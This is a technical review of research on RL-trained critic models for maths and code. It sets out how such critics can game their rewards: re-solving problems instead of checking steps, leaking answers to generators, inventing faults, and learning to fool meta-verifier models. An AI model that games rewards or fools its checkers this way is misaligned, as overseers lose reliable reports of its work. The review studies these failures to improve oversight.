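A critic can earn a reward for correct verdicts without reading the steps. It can solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the solution's, and say "correct" only if the two match. Suppose the critic solves 60% of the problems and, when it fails, never gives the same wrong answer as the solution. If half of the solutions are correct, it accepts 60% of those and rejects all of the incorrect ones, so its verdict accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80%.

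Solving each problem again and comparing answers may be enough to account for the R1-based SFT critic's verdict accuracy. The model it started from solves 49.2% of the AIME 2025 problems. Using this method, that model would accept at least 49.2% of the correct solutions, and probably more, because correct solutions cluster on the problems it can solve more easily. It would reject every wrong solution whose mistake it didn't repeat. That gives an accuracy of 0.492 × 0.492 + 0.508 = 75%, minus something for repeated mistakes, compared with the critic's 78.9%. The critic may therefore be solving the problems again, but its verdict accuracy doesn't show that it is.

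RefCritic's prompt tells the critic not to solve the problem, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the critic follows this instruction. During reinforcement learning, the average critique grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen critic and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the R1 critic. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign of more detailed checking, but critiques this long could easily both check the steps in detail and solve a competition problem.

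A verdict reward based on the final answer can even punish a critic for finding a real fault. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a different group than RefCritic, gives an example. The problem asks how many digits follow the decimal point when 1/2¹⁰ is written as a decimal. The answer is 10, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gets it by "multiplying the base by the number of digits in the base", which is nonsense. A verdict reward gives 0 to a critic that correctly objects to this step, and 1 to a critic that works out the answer, sees that it matches and approves the solution.

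Solutions that reach the right final answer despite a faulty step are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, they make up 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer. Suppose a critic checks every step perfectly, and half of the solutions it sees have the right answer. It earns the reward on all the wrong answers but on only 48.2% of the right ones, so it averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.482 = 0.74. A critic that ignores the steps and solves 60% of the problems itself averages 0.80. On MATH, only 18.8% of the solutions with right answers contain a faulty step, so the perfect checker averages 0.91, and a critic that ignores the steps would have to solve more than 81% of the problems to do better. So the harder the problems are, the more a reward for judging the final answer can favour solving over checking, if the critic can still solve a good share of them.

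Solutions with a right answer and a faulty step are therefore the best test for this shortcut, because a critic that only compares answers will accept nearly all of them. ProcessBench has many such solutions, but DeepCritic and RefCritic both pool them with other faulty solutions in their results.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer model answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They prompted all three models without training any of them. In a pilot on maths problems, one proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio for a family of sequences. It claimed without a proper argument that a straight-line sequence gives the maximum. The critic adopted the claim and did the arithmetic, and the final answer was right. The score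 would count the critic's agreement as a success, even though no model had checked the step that mattered. On another problem, about handing out candy to 25 students, the critic again confirmed the arithmetic and endorsed an answer of 300, which was wrong. Elasky and colleagues dropped maths problems graded by final answer and kept programming and logic puzzles.

### Checking for a bypass

*RealCritic* tries to avoid the weakness of verdicts by scoring the correction instead. The model critiques another model's solution to a problem step by step, then writes a corrected solution. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right answer. Half of the given solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%.

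But a model can also do well here by solving the problem again. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% over the eight question sets, against a 50% baseline. When it answered the same questions without seeing anyone's solution, it averaged 58.6%. Four of the six models tested, including GPT-4o, would have done better on this benchmark by ignoring the solution they were supposed to critique. The exceptions are Mistral Large (61.0% with the solution, 58.9% without) and o1-mini (65.6% and 59.3%).

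The *RealCritic* team anticipated this shortcut. The prompt tells the model to keep the original solution up to the faulty step, correct that step and continue from there. The team also wrote a check, run by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that disqualifies a critique in two cases:

- The model solves the problem first and writes the critique afterwards.
- The model identifies an error but doesn't correct the reasoning at that point, and goes around it with a solution of its own.

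Expert annotators then reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required procedure, so the team decided not to make the check a compulsory part of the benchmark.

The 98% is how often the models obeyed the prompt, not how often the automatic check catches a violation. The sample contained only two violations, so the annotators had almost nothing to test the check on. The check also covers only the text a model shows. A model such as o1-mini reasons privately before it answers, so it can solve the problem in that private reasoning and still write its critique in the right order.

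The result is also hard to apply to trained critics. The models in *RealCritic* were prompted, and bypassing the error earned them no reward. Training with a revision reward would change that, so a critic that almost never bypassed the error before training could do so often afterwards. Testing this would require running the check on the same critic before and after reinforcement learning.

### Giving the answer away

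When a separate generator writes the revision, the corresponding shortcut is answer leakage, which the revision reward directly encourages. Suppose the critic can solve half of the problems that the generator gets wrong, and a good explanation without the answer leads to a correct revision 20% of the time. Explaining the error then earns an average revision reward of 0.20, while giving the answer earns 0.50 if the generator copies it. RefCritic's combined reward adds 1 to both for the correct verdict, so the gap stays the same. A localization or verdict reward doesn't encourage leakage, because no generator is involved.

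Yang and colleagues found that one of their comparison critics, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, leaked answers to the generator. They had told it to stop at the first incorrect step and not produce the final answer, but it often continued to the end of the solution and included the right answer in its critique. They therefore list its revision results separately. On the 500 MATH problems, the 7B generator reached 80.0% accuracy with this critic and 77.2% with DeepCritic. A 72B generator, which starts at 77.0%, reached 83.4% and 82.0%. The gap would be expected to shrink with a stronger generator if the extra help came from the critic's own answers, since a strong generator needs them less often. However, the gaps are only 14 and 7 problems, so this is weak evidence.

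The team doesn't report checking whether DeepCritic's critiques leak the answer, and the critique it prints in full does. The example asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. While discussing step 3, which it then approves, the trained critic computes 2⁸ = (2⁴)² and concludes that "the correct remainder is 1, not 3". It repeats the answer under step 4. In the revision experiments, the generator receives the critique as written, so a critique like this one would give it the answer.

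We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but it matters for interpreting DeepCritic's most interesting revision result, in which a 7B critic helped a 72B generator. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that weak models may be able to supervise stronger ones. That conclusion is reasonable if the critic mostly points out errors. But if it mostly supplies answers, the gain comes from problems that the small model happens to solve and the large one doesn't, and it would disappear on problems the critic can't solve.

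Tang and colleagues took more precautions with RefCritic. Their prompt forbids the critic to reveal any answer, and they used rules to screen out example critiques that might give away the solution. The critic also writes its long reasoning separately from its suggestions, and by their description the generator receives only the suggestions, which stops accidental leaks from the reasoning. But they screened the examples before SFT and introduced the revision reward later, and they don't report how many critiques contained the answer after reinforcement learning. CTRL relies on a similar prompt instruction against revealing the answer.

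Measuring the share of suggestions that contain the answer would be especially informative for RefCritic, because only the second of its two training phases rewards successful repairs, and therefore rewards leaking the answer. If that share stayed flat in the first phase and rose in the second, the repair reward would be the likely cause.

Counting exact answers would miss subtler leaks, such as a critique that gives every step except the last. A better test is to remove the answer and any worked solution from the critique and have the generator revise again. Another is to give the generator only the verdict. If the revisions are nearly as good with the verdict alone, the explanation contributes little. Akyürek and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 and found that the fixed message "Improve the answer." worked almost as well as their trained critic.

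### A right verdict with an invented fault

If a solution is wrong, a critic can earn the verdict reward by rejecting it for any reason. The localization and revision rewards are stricter, but a critic can still earn either one with a false argument, as the examples from DeepCritic and CTRL showed.

*RealCritic* measured how often a model not trained as a critic reaches the right verdict with a poor analysis. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued solutions to problems from MATH, and graduate students in scientific subjects compared each critique with a reference solution. They counted an analysis as poor if it missed the true error in a solution the model had correctly rejected, or claimed that a step was wrong in a solution it had correctly accepted. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis, so about a third of the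 right verdicts came with a bad explanation. The percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques, 32 of them with a right verdict and a poor analysis, so the true value of the 26.0% figure could easily be eight points higher or lower.

The students' other category is less useful. When the verdict was wrong, they marked a critique as low quality only if its analysis contradicted its own verdict. A critique that misses an error and consistently praises the solution therefore counts as high quality, which is why 14.6% of the critiques are rated high quality despite a wrong verdict.

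The nearest comparable figure for a critic trained with reinforcement learning comes from Critique-RL, where GPT-4o rated 93.3% of the sampled critiques as high quality. The sample included only critiques that had led to a correction, and the two figures come from different graders with different standards, so we can't conclude from them that training reduced the problem.

### How judges reach the right verdict

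Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how a model arrives at its verdict. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each pair, the stronger model served as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one as judge. The judge sometimes saw only the proposed answer, which put it in much the same position as a critic, and sometimes also saw the critic's opening statement or a full debate.

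Claude Opus then reviewed the judges' written reasoning using a questionnaire. It recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem independently (verification), relied on what the other models had said (shortcut), or justified accepting a wrong answer (rationalization). The table shows how often the judge verified the answer when its verdict was right. The last column gives the gain in macro-F1 from a full debate, compared with letting the proposer argue for its answer without a critic.

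| Judge | Task | Saw answer only | Saw answer and one critique | Saw full debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 94% | 97% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 78% | 100% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67% | 16% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 61% | 25% | 53% | −0.2 |

The last two judges did less checking themselves when they had a critique to read. When it judged the answer alone, gpt-oss-20B verified the answer in two thirds of the cases it got right, but with one critique it did so in only 16%. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, so measuring only its verdicts would have missed this drop. Even when they saw only the answer, these two judges reached a third or more of their right verdicts without working through the problem.

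These judges were prompted, not trained. A single model reviewer labelled their transcripts, and no human checked a sample of the labels for agreement. The reviewer also added behaviours to its list as it went, and the team didn't go back over the earlier transcripts. For programming, it reviewed about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and true answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore rely on contrasts rather than absolute rates. Some contrasts are very large, such as shortcut rates of 5% and 94% in two conditions under the same prompt, and a reviewer with a constant bias couldn't produce those.

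Verification is also easy to imitate. One programming task asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's code rejects s only if it is below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the code, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. None of these checks tested the faulty condition. After reading the critic's objection, the judge derived the minimum itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, which neither of the other models had tested. The subtree sizes of a three-node tree add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have rejected this input. Both verdicts came with what looked like careful checking, so to tell them apart, a grader has to ask whether any of the checks would have failed if the step were wrong.

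Some critics in the study invented faults. One traced a correct program on a sample input but left out a line that lowers a counter, so its trace gave −1 instead of the expected 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Invented traces like this appeared in 3.0% to 10.7% of the critics' decisions on the programming problems, and in 65% to 85% of their rejections of correct programs.

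A verdict reward would penalize these critiques because the programs were correct. But if a program had contained an unrelated bug, the same false trace would have earned the full reward. A milder case occurred in the study. A proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right output is 1. The critic correctly rejected the program and identified this input as a failure, but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. A reward based on the verdict would not reflect this error.

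Pressure to find faults may lead models to invent them more often. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that the program explicitly guards against. The judge's prompt had told it to construct a counterexample, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to make one up. A simpler prompt improved the same judge's performance without a critic, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A critic that trains mostly on wrong solutions could come under similar pressure, since an invented fault would usually go unpunished.

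Researchers can test whether a critic checks the step by grading its explanation against a reference solution or, for a program, by running the code. Some groups now include such a check in the reward and call it meta-verification.

### Does locating errors without step labels answer the worry?

Tang and colleagues' results with RefCritic are good evidence against some of these doubts. RefCritic was trained only on verdicts and successful repairs, never on step labels, yet the Qwen version scores 68.0 on ProcessBench, against 49.7 for the model it started from. A critic could not identify a step by always giving the same verdict or by comparing final answers, so RefCritic's objections must have some connection to particular steps.

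It is less clear that the verdict and repair rewards taught RefCritic to find errors. Its ProcessBench results don't include the critic trained only with SFT. That stage trained the model on critiques by a 32B reasoning model, and reasoning models are good at finding errors without being trained as critics. The 14B model distilled from R1 scores 68.8 on ProcessBench when prompted to act as a critic, about the same as the Qwen version of RefCritic after all its training. Imitation could account for much of the Qwen critic's gain, and a score for the SFT stage would show how much.

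The scoring procedure can also find the faulty step for the critic. RefCritic writes ordinary prose, so Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reads the solution and the critique and picks out the step that the critic considers wrong. Qwen doesn't see the problem, which limits how much it can work out for itself. All the critics that the team ran went through the same procedure, which makes the comparison fairer. But suppose a critic solves the opening cosine problem afresh and writes only that cos 208° equals −cos 28° and the answer should be 152. Qwen can still find the line that contradicts this and return step 2, and the critic gets credit for a step it never named.

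A critic can also legitimately check a solution by solving the problem itself and looking for where the two solutions diverge. Human markers often do this. The method goes wrong when a solution takes an unfamiliar but valid route, because the difference looks like an error, and when a faulty argument reaches the expected answer. ProcessBench could show how RefCritic handles the second case if Tang and colleagues reported its accuracy on solutions with a right answer and a faulty step.

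The F1 also can't reveal answer leakage, because no generator takes part, or an invented fault at the right step.

The table lists the shortcuts, the rewards that reinforce them, the tests that detect them, and the teams that have run those tests.

| Shortcut | Reward that pays for it | Test that exposes it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common verdict | Verdict, if the data are unbalanced | Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, or a separate score for each | Yang and colleagues report separate scores and Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. Tang and colleagues balanced RefCritic's training data but don't describe balancing the AIME test |
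| Naming the most common step | Localization | Comparison with a critic that knows only the positions | Not reported for DeepCritic or RefCritic |
| Solving the problem and comparing answers | Verdict | Separate score for solutions with a right answer and a faulty step | ProcessBench contains such solutions, but the DeepCritic and RefCritic results pool them with others |
| Replacing the solution instead of correcting it | Revision | Check that the correction follows from the critique | Tang and colleagues in *RealCritic*, on prompted models only: 98 of 100 complied |
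| Giving the generator the answer | Revision | Remove the answer from the critique and revise again | Not reported for DeepCritic or RefCritic. Yang and colleagues observed leakage in a distilled R1 model, and Tang and colleagues screened RefCritic's SFT examples |
| Rejecting a wrong solution for a false reason | Verdict, localization and revision | Grade the explanation against a reference | Tang and colleagues in *RealCritic*, on an untrained model: 26.0% of critiques had a right verdict and a poor analysis. Xi and colleagues, on a trained critic's successful critiques only: 93.3% were of high quality |

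## Can the explanation itself be rewarded?

Step, verdict and revision rewards don't score the text of the critique, so a critic can earn any of them in full with an invented fault. Scoring the text requires a grader, and the grades are only as good as the grader's knowledge of the real fault. Some groups have used people as graders, and others have used a second model. In more recent work, the critic must give evidence that a grader can test.

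### Human ratings and planted bugs

OpenAI trained a critic using human ratings before DeepCritic and CTRL. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code written by ChatGPT and attaches each comment to a quoted passage. Contractors rated several critiques of the same program, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their overall ratings. It then used PPO to train the critic to score well with the reward model.

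Rating free-form critiques is hard because a contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may overlook the same bug as the critic. So for most of the training data, a contractor first edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then compared three model critiques with the description, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

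Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed with each other less when the code had no known bug, which made the reward model worse.

They also paid contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, to write their own critiques, which took about 50 minutes each. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The second figure matters more for real use, because planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. The team doesn't claim to have compared the model with the best human reviewers. The contractors wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the Python library in question.

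A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch the bug and also more likely to invent one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. It invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but on natural errors it could also be less thorough. The team therefore added a search that generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of comments.

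Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With c = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search keeps the short critique. With c = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it keeps the long one. Changing c moves the critic along the trade-off, but McAleese and colleagues don't know which point is best. Finding out would require training a separate coding model with help from each version of the critic.

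Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than critiques by people working alone.

### A second model that checks the critic

Collecting the ratings for CriticGPT took several months. A trained model can rate critiques far more cheaply, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built one for mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so mathematical experts scored a set of model-written proofs instead. A complete proof gets 1, a broadly sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The critic, which the team calls a verifier, writes an analysis of the proof and gives its own score. Its reward is a product:

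reward = format × score × meta

- Format is 1 if the output contains the analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.
- Score is 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|.
- Meta is a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 that another model, the meta-verifier, gives the analysis.

The team first trained a critic with only the format and score terms. Such a critic can still earn the full reward with invented faults. Experts then rated analyses written by this critic, and the team trained the meta-verifier with reinforcement learning to reproduce their ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. Its instructions are to give an analysis 0 if every fault it reports is unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are or if the faults are real but don't justify the score. Finally, the team trained the critic again with all three terms.

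If the meta-verifier follows its instructions correctly, the rewards work out like this:

| Expert's score | Critic reports | Critic's score | Score term | Meta term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Only a trivial slip, which is real | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Only invented errors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
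| 0 | No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows depend on an unusual instruction that the meta-verifier must accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the score term penalizes a missed fault.

The meta term discourages the critic from reporting minor faults. Suppose the critic finds a possible minor error, which has probability p of being real, in a proof that is otherwise sound. If it reports the error and scores the proof 0.5, its reward is 1 when the error is real and 0 when it isn't, or p on average. If it reports no error and scores the proof 1, its average reward is 1 − p/2. Reporting therefore gives a higher average reward only when p is above 2/3. Without the meta term, a false report would still earn 0.5, and the threshold would be 1/2. For a possible fatal error, the threshold is 1/2 with or without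 the meta term.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critic's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's proof scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so the average would have risen in the same way if the critic had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after this training would show whether they had improved, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

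The average also includes analyses that report no fault, which normally get a rating of 1. If these made up 40% of the analyses, an overall average of 0.85 would mean an average of only 0.75 for the analyses that did report a fault.

Shao and colleagues use the same terms to train a generator to criticize its own proofs. The generator's reward is 0.76 × the proof's score plus 0.24 × the product of the score and meta terms for its self-analysis. If it writes a fatally flawed proof, it gets 0.24 for correctly explaining the flaw and 0 for claiming the proof is correct. Human experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is outside evidence that the whole method works, but the team doesn't report what the system would have scored without meta-verification.

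*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a proof critic with a meta-verifier's ratings, but its meta-verifier rates each analysis by how well it agrees with an expert's assessment of the proof. Having the expert's assessment should make a plausible but false analysis easier to reject. The trained critic then reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings accept it. On held-out proofs, it scored an F1 of 82.1 and did substantially better than GPT-5.5. That score reflects both the training and the repeated reading. Requiring eight acceptances also makes the critic more likely to reject sound proofs. If the readings were independent, a critic that accepts a sound proof 95% of the time on one reading would accept it on all eight only 66% of the time.

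### Criteria taken from human critiques

An expert's critique is more informative than a rating because it states which points matter. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those points as the reward. Its critic reads two responses to the same request, writes a comparison and picks the better one, but doesn't look for faulty steps. With only two choices, the critic often picks correctly even when its argument is bad.

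The training set has 60,000 pairs of responses, each labeled with the better one, and 12,000 of them also come with a human critique. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned these critiques into lists of key points. Li and colleagues then trained one model to write such a list from the request and the two responses alone, and another to compare the critic's text with the list. The second model marks each point as a match, as missing or as incorrect, meaning that the critic got it wrong. With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the quality of the critique is

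2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If the list has five points and the critic gets three right, omits one and gets one wrong, its quality is 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had omitted the point it got wrong, its quality would be 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so a wrong statement lowers quality more than an omission does.

A critique with the right pick earns a reward of 1 plus a multiple of this quality, while one with the wrong pick earns 0 however good its text. Li and colleagues want to avoid rewarding good-looking reasoning that leads to the wrong choice. If every critique in a group makes the wrong pick, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The critic then rewrites one of these critiques, seeing the list and the marks but not the right pick, and a successful rewrite is added to the group.

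An ablation in EnGRICH removed only the quality term. GPT-5.5 then judged how often the critique behind a correct pick disagreed with the main arguments of the human critique. For a 12B model, this happened in 25.8% of correct picks without the quality term and 17.1% with it. Adding the term raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks only from 68.1% to 70.3%. So in EnGRICH too, rewarding the explanation improved the explanation more than the judgement. The comparison with human critiques is better evidence than a score from the model that supplied the reward, though it still relies on a model to judge agreement.

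The key-point score in EnGRICH's reward penalizes omissions, but it does not penalize a critic for inventing a fault that concerns none of the listed points. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta term penalizes invented faults but not omissions. EnGRICH's list also has a weaker basis for the 48,000 pairs without a human critique. For these pairs, the list-writing model gets a higher reward when its list gives higher quality scores to critiques with the right pick, whether or not a person would have listed those points. This further training still helped, since the share of poorly supported correct picks rose to 23.0% when the team froze the list-writing model after its initial training.

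### Critiques that carry evidence

Grading is easier if the critic must supply something specific to check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this a witness, meaning an object that proves an error and that a reader can check against a short excerpt of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines.

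Step 2 of the cosine solution treats cos θ and cos(180° − θ) as equal. θ = 30° is a counterexample, because the two values are about 0.87 and −0.87. A grader can confirm this with a calculator, without solving the problem. Asking for a counterexample would also have exposed DeepCritic's false argument about four consecutive even numbers, because the claim it attacked is true and has none. However, a counterexample can't show that a step lacks a justification. Marro and colleagues allow a separate type of claim for such gaps, in which the critic points to the missing argument, but checking it takes more judgement.

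They used witnesses to compare eight models, not to train a critic. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, the other models answered, and the model that wrote the question could accept each answer or attack it with a witness. A panel of models judged the attacks, and people with a master's degree or doctorate decided the cases on which the panel disagreed. When a single model replaced the people, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, so at most one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. A ranking can stay the same despite many wrong decisions on individual attacks, so this is weaker evidence that a model can judge a single claimed fault correctly.

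A valid witness shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if no critic produces one. Marro and colleagues found that 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of these pairs must be wrong, so the critics had missed an error. The true rate of missed errors could be higher, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

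For code, *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains its critic to predict from a failing program's code how it fails, for example by a syntax error, a wrong output or a timeout. The label comes from running the program, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. However, it gives little information about the cause. The program that double-counted substrings in the CTRL example would be labeled only as giving a wrong output, as would programs with many unrelated bugs.

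A critic can mark the faulty region of an image with a box. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) compared boxes with written explanations as the evidence that a meta-verifier checks. Training worked substantially better with boxes, as long as the verdict and the evidence had separate objectives.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, apply the same idea to mathematical proofs by splitting the critic's work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists every error it suspects, with the reason each might be fatal. The validator takes one suspected error at a time, with the full proof in view, and decides whether it is not an error, a minor one or a substantial one. The system rejects the proof if the validator is confident enough that any error is substantial.

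The validator has to be strict, because a longer list of suspected errors gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If the critic lists seven suspected errors in each sound proof and the validator wrongly confirms each error with a probability of 1%, the system rejects about 7% of sound proofs.

The team trained the validator with GRPO. Every error proposed against a sound proof counts as a false accusation. For an unsound proof, an untrained copy of the validator is given the reference solution and judges each proposed error five times. If it judges the error substantial at least three times, the error counts as substantial; otherwise the team discards it. The table shows the share of unsound proofs that each method rejects when it may wrongly reject at most 5% of the sound ones. The underlying model is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The first two sets contain competition problems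 and the third contains research-level ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 verdicts on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposer and untrained validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Proposer and trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On two of the three sets, most of the gain comes from splitting the work between a proposer and a validator, before any training. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer could find, so training could add almost nothing. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the test proofs.

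### Can the critic fool the checker?

A meta-verifier is also a language model, so a critic may learn to fool it. GRPO makes this more likely. Suppose the critic writes eight analyses of a flawed proof, each with the right score but an invented fault. The meta-verifier rejects seven and mistakenly accepts one. The accepted analysis gets a large advantage because it is the only success in its group, so training strongly reinforces its invented fault. A third model added to check the meta-verifier could be fooled too.

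The usual reply is that checking gets easier at each level. Shao and colleagues say that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticizing a critique is easier than writing the critique, and reports experiments with people and models in which this also held at further levels. If so, the regress ends at the level where a person, or a model that people have tested, can check the claim reliably.

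Nie and colleagues made the most direct measurement, testing how well gpt-oss-120b separated bad cases from good ones in two tasks on research-level proofs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging single proposed errors. Some of that gap may come from proposals that are easy to dismiss, but the gap is large, and the same model did both tasks.

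However, the proposer in that experiment earned no reward for getting errors past the validator, and the critics in Marro and colleagues' study weren't trained against their judges. Checking can be easy on ordinary claims but still fail on claims that training has selected because they passed the check. Shao and colleagues did train a critic against its checker, but they measured the result with the same checker. None of these studies trained a critic against a checker and then had people grade the explanations, which is the experiment needed to support the reply. Elasky and colleagues' results also give some reason for doubt, since their weaker judges did less checking of their own once they had a critique to read.

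Fooling the checker is harder when the rating depends on something the critic can't influence, such as the planted bug in CriticGPT or the expert's assessment of each proof in *AdvancedMathBench*. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier has a weaker safeguard because it learned from expert ratings of an earlier critic's analyses, and the critic's analyses may come to differ from those as it changes. A numerical counterexample or a failing test is the best safeguard where one exists, because the standard for checking it stays the same as the critic improves.

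Easier checking doesn't help with errors that the critic never reports. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts' proof scores covered that gap at first, but the team replaced them with automatic labels in the last two rounds of training. The critic analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews the faults it reports. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof is labelled 1, meaning sound. DeepSeekMath-V2 reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figure. Repetition helps with errors that the critic finds occasionally. If it finds an error in 5% of its attempts, 64 independent attempts will miss it only about 4% of the time. But a proof whose errors it never finds is labelled sound, and the next round of training penalizes any critic that reports those errors.

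## Do trained critics work on problems, models and domains they were not trained on?

Each of these critics learned from a limited set of problems, and several also learned from a single generator's revisions. In use, a critic may be applied to harder problems, another subject, or a generator stronger than itself. Some researchers also hope that training a model to critique makes it better at solving problems.

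To measure transfer, it is fairer to compare a trained critic with an untrained copy, or with the critic after supervised fine-tuning alone, than with no critic. A comparison with no critic also counts what the generator gains from a second attempt and what an untrained critic could already contribute. The gain also has to exceed the noise between training runs. In Xi and colleagues' tests, a tiny change in one weight moved accuracy by about a point, so a gain of that size is weak evidence. Averaging over many sampled answers doesn't remove this noise, because the answers all depend on the same trained critic.

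### New problems in mathematics

The clearest evidence of transfer to new problems comes from DeepCritic. Its better version learned only from PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH. Yang and colleagues then tested it on school arithmetic and olympiad problems, with solutions by other models. These are its F1 scores for naming the first faulty step:

| Test set | Untrained | After SFT | After RL with human labels |
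|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 25.6 | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| MR-GSM8K | 48.1 | 67.1 | 77.3 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K part | 42.9 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| ProcessBench, MATH part | 36.6 | 61.2 | 72.9 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench part | 25.5 | 46.0 | 60.9 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | 25.9 | 43.0 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning added 12.1 points on PRM800K's own test solutions, and 14.9 and 14.2 points on the two olympiad sets, which are the furthest from the training problems in difficulty. The critic is less accurate on olympiad problems than on school arithmetic, but that was also true before training.

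The MATH row is weaker evidence than it looks because the critic had probably seen many of its problems in training, though with different solutions. PRM800K's training set includes 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and ProcessBench draws on the same test set. The olympiad rows don't have this weakness.

Critique-RL's figures are more mixed. Xi and colleagues trained their critics on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA and report an average gain of 5.70 points on two other test sets for the 7B model. These are the accuracies after one revision:

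| Critic (7B) | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 19.4 |
| SFT | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| Retroformer | 84.0 | 20.0 |
| CTRL | 85.1 | 21.1 |
| Critique-RL | 89.7 | 21.4 |

The 5.70-point gain is the average of a 9.4-point gain on SVAMP and a 2.0-point gain on TheoremQA. SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K, so its problems are new but of a familiar kind. TheoremQA questions each require a particular theorem, and they cover physics, finance, electrical engineering and computer science as well as mathematics. On TheoremQA, Critique-RL leads CTRL by 0.3 points. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 800 questions, which would make that lead two questions and the lead over the SFT critic about seven questions.

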